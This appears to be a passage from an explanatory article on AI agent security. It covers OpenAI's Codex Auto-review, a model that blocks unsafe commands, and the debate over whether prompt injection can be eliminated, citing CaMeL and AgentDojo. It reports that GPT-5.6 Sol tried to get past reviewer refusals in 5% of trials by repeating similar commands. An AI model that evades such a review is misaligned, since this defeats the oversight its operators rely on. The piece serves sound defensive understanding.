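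OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands that would run outside a restricted area of the computer and blocks those it considers unsafe. OpenAI tested whether agents respected these decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of trials, mostly by repeating a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test did not measure whether an attacker could persuade the reviewing model to approve a harmful command.

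Automatic reviewers do not get tired, and they leave people with fewer decisions to make. But they are also models that act on proxy signals. A payment to a paper merchant for a normal amount looks safe to a reviewer that does not know the merchant's real account number, however carefully it examines the request.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

Researchers disagree about whether developers can eliminate prompt injection or only contain it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees as long as they and their defences depend on current language models. They note that image classifiers remain vulnerable to adversarial examples after more than a decade of research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warned in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be preventable in the way that SQL injection attacks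 on databases are.

Others can point to rapid progress. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, and CaMeL's developers put the word "defeating" in their paper's title. Three of those developers, Debenedetti, Daniel Fabian and Florian Tramèr, also helped write the paper on design patterns. The two papers' positions are compatible because CaMeL's guarantee applies only to an agent that plans its actions before it reads outside material. It does not cover an agent that reads a page and then decides what to do next.

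The usefulness of designs like CaMeL therefore depends on how much work an agent can plan in advance. CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points on AgentDojo suggests that agents can plan a good deal of routine office work this way. But AgentDojo's tasks are simulated and fairly short, and people increasingly want agents to work for hours and respond to what they find. For such work, developers still have to rely mainly on better recognition of attacks and on limits to what the agent can do.

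The acceptable failure rate also depends on those limits. An attack success rate of 0.1% may be tolerable for an agent that can pay known suppliers up to $500 at a time, but it would not be for one that can move billions of dollars, the scale of the theft from Binance in October 2026.
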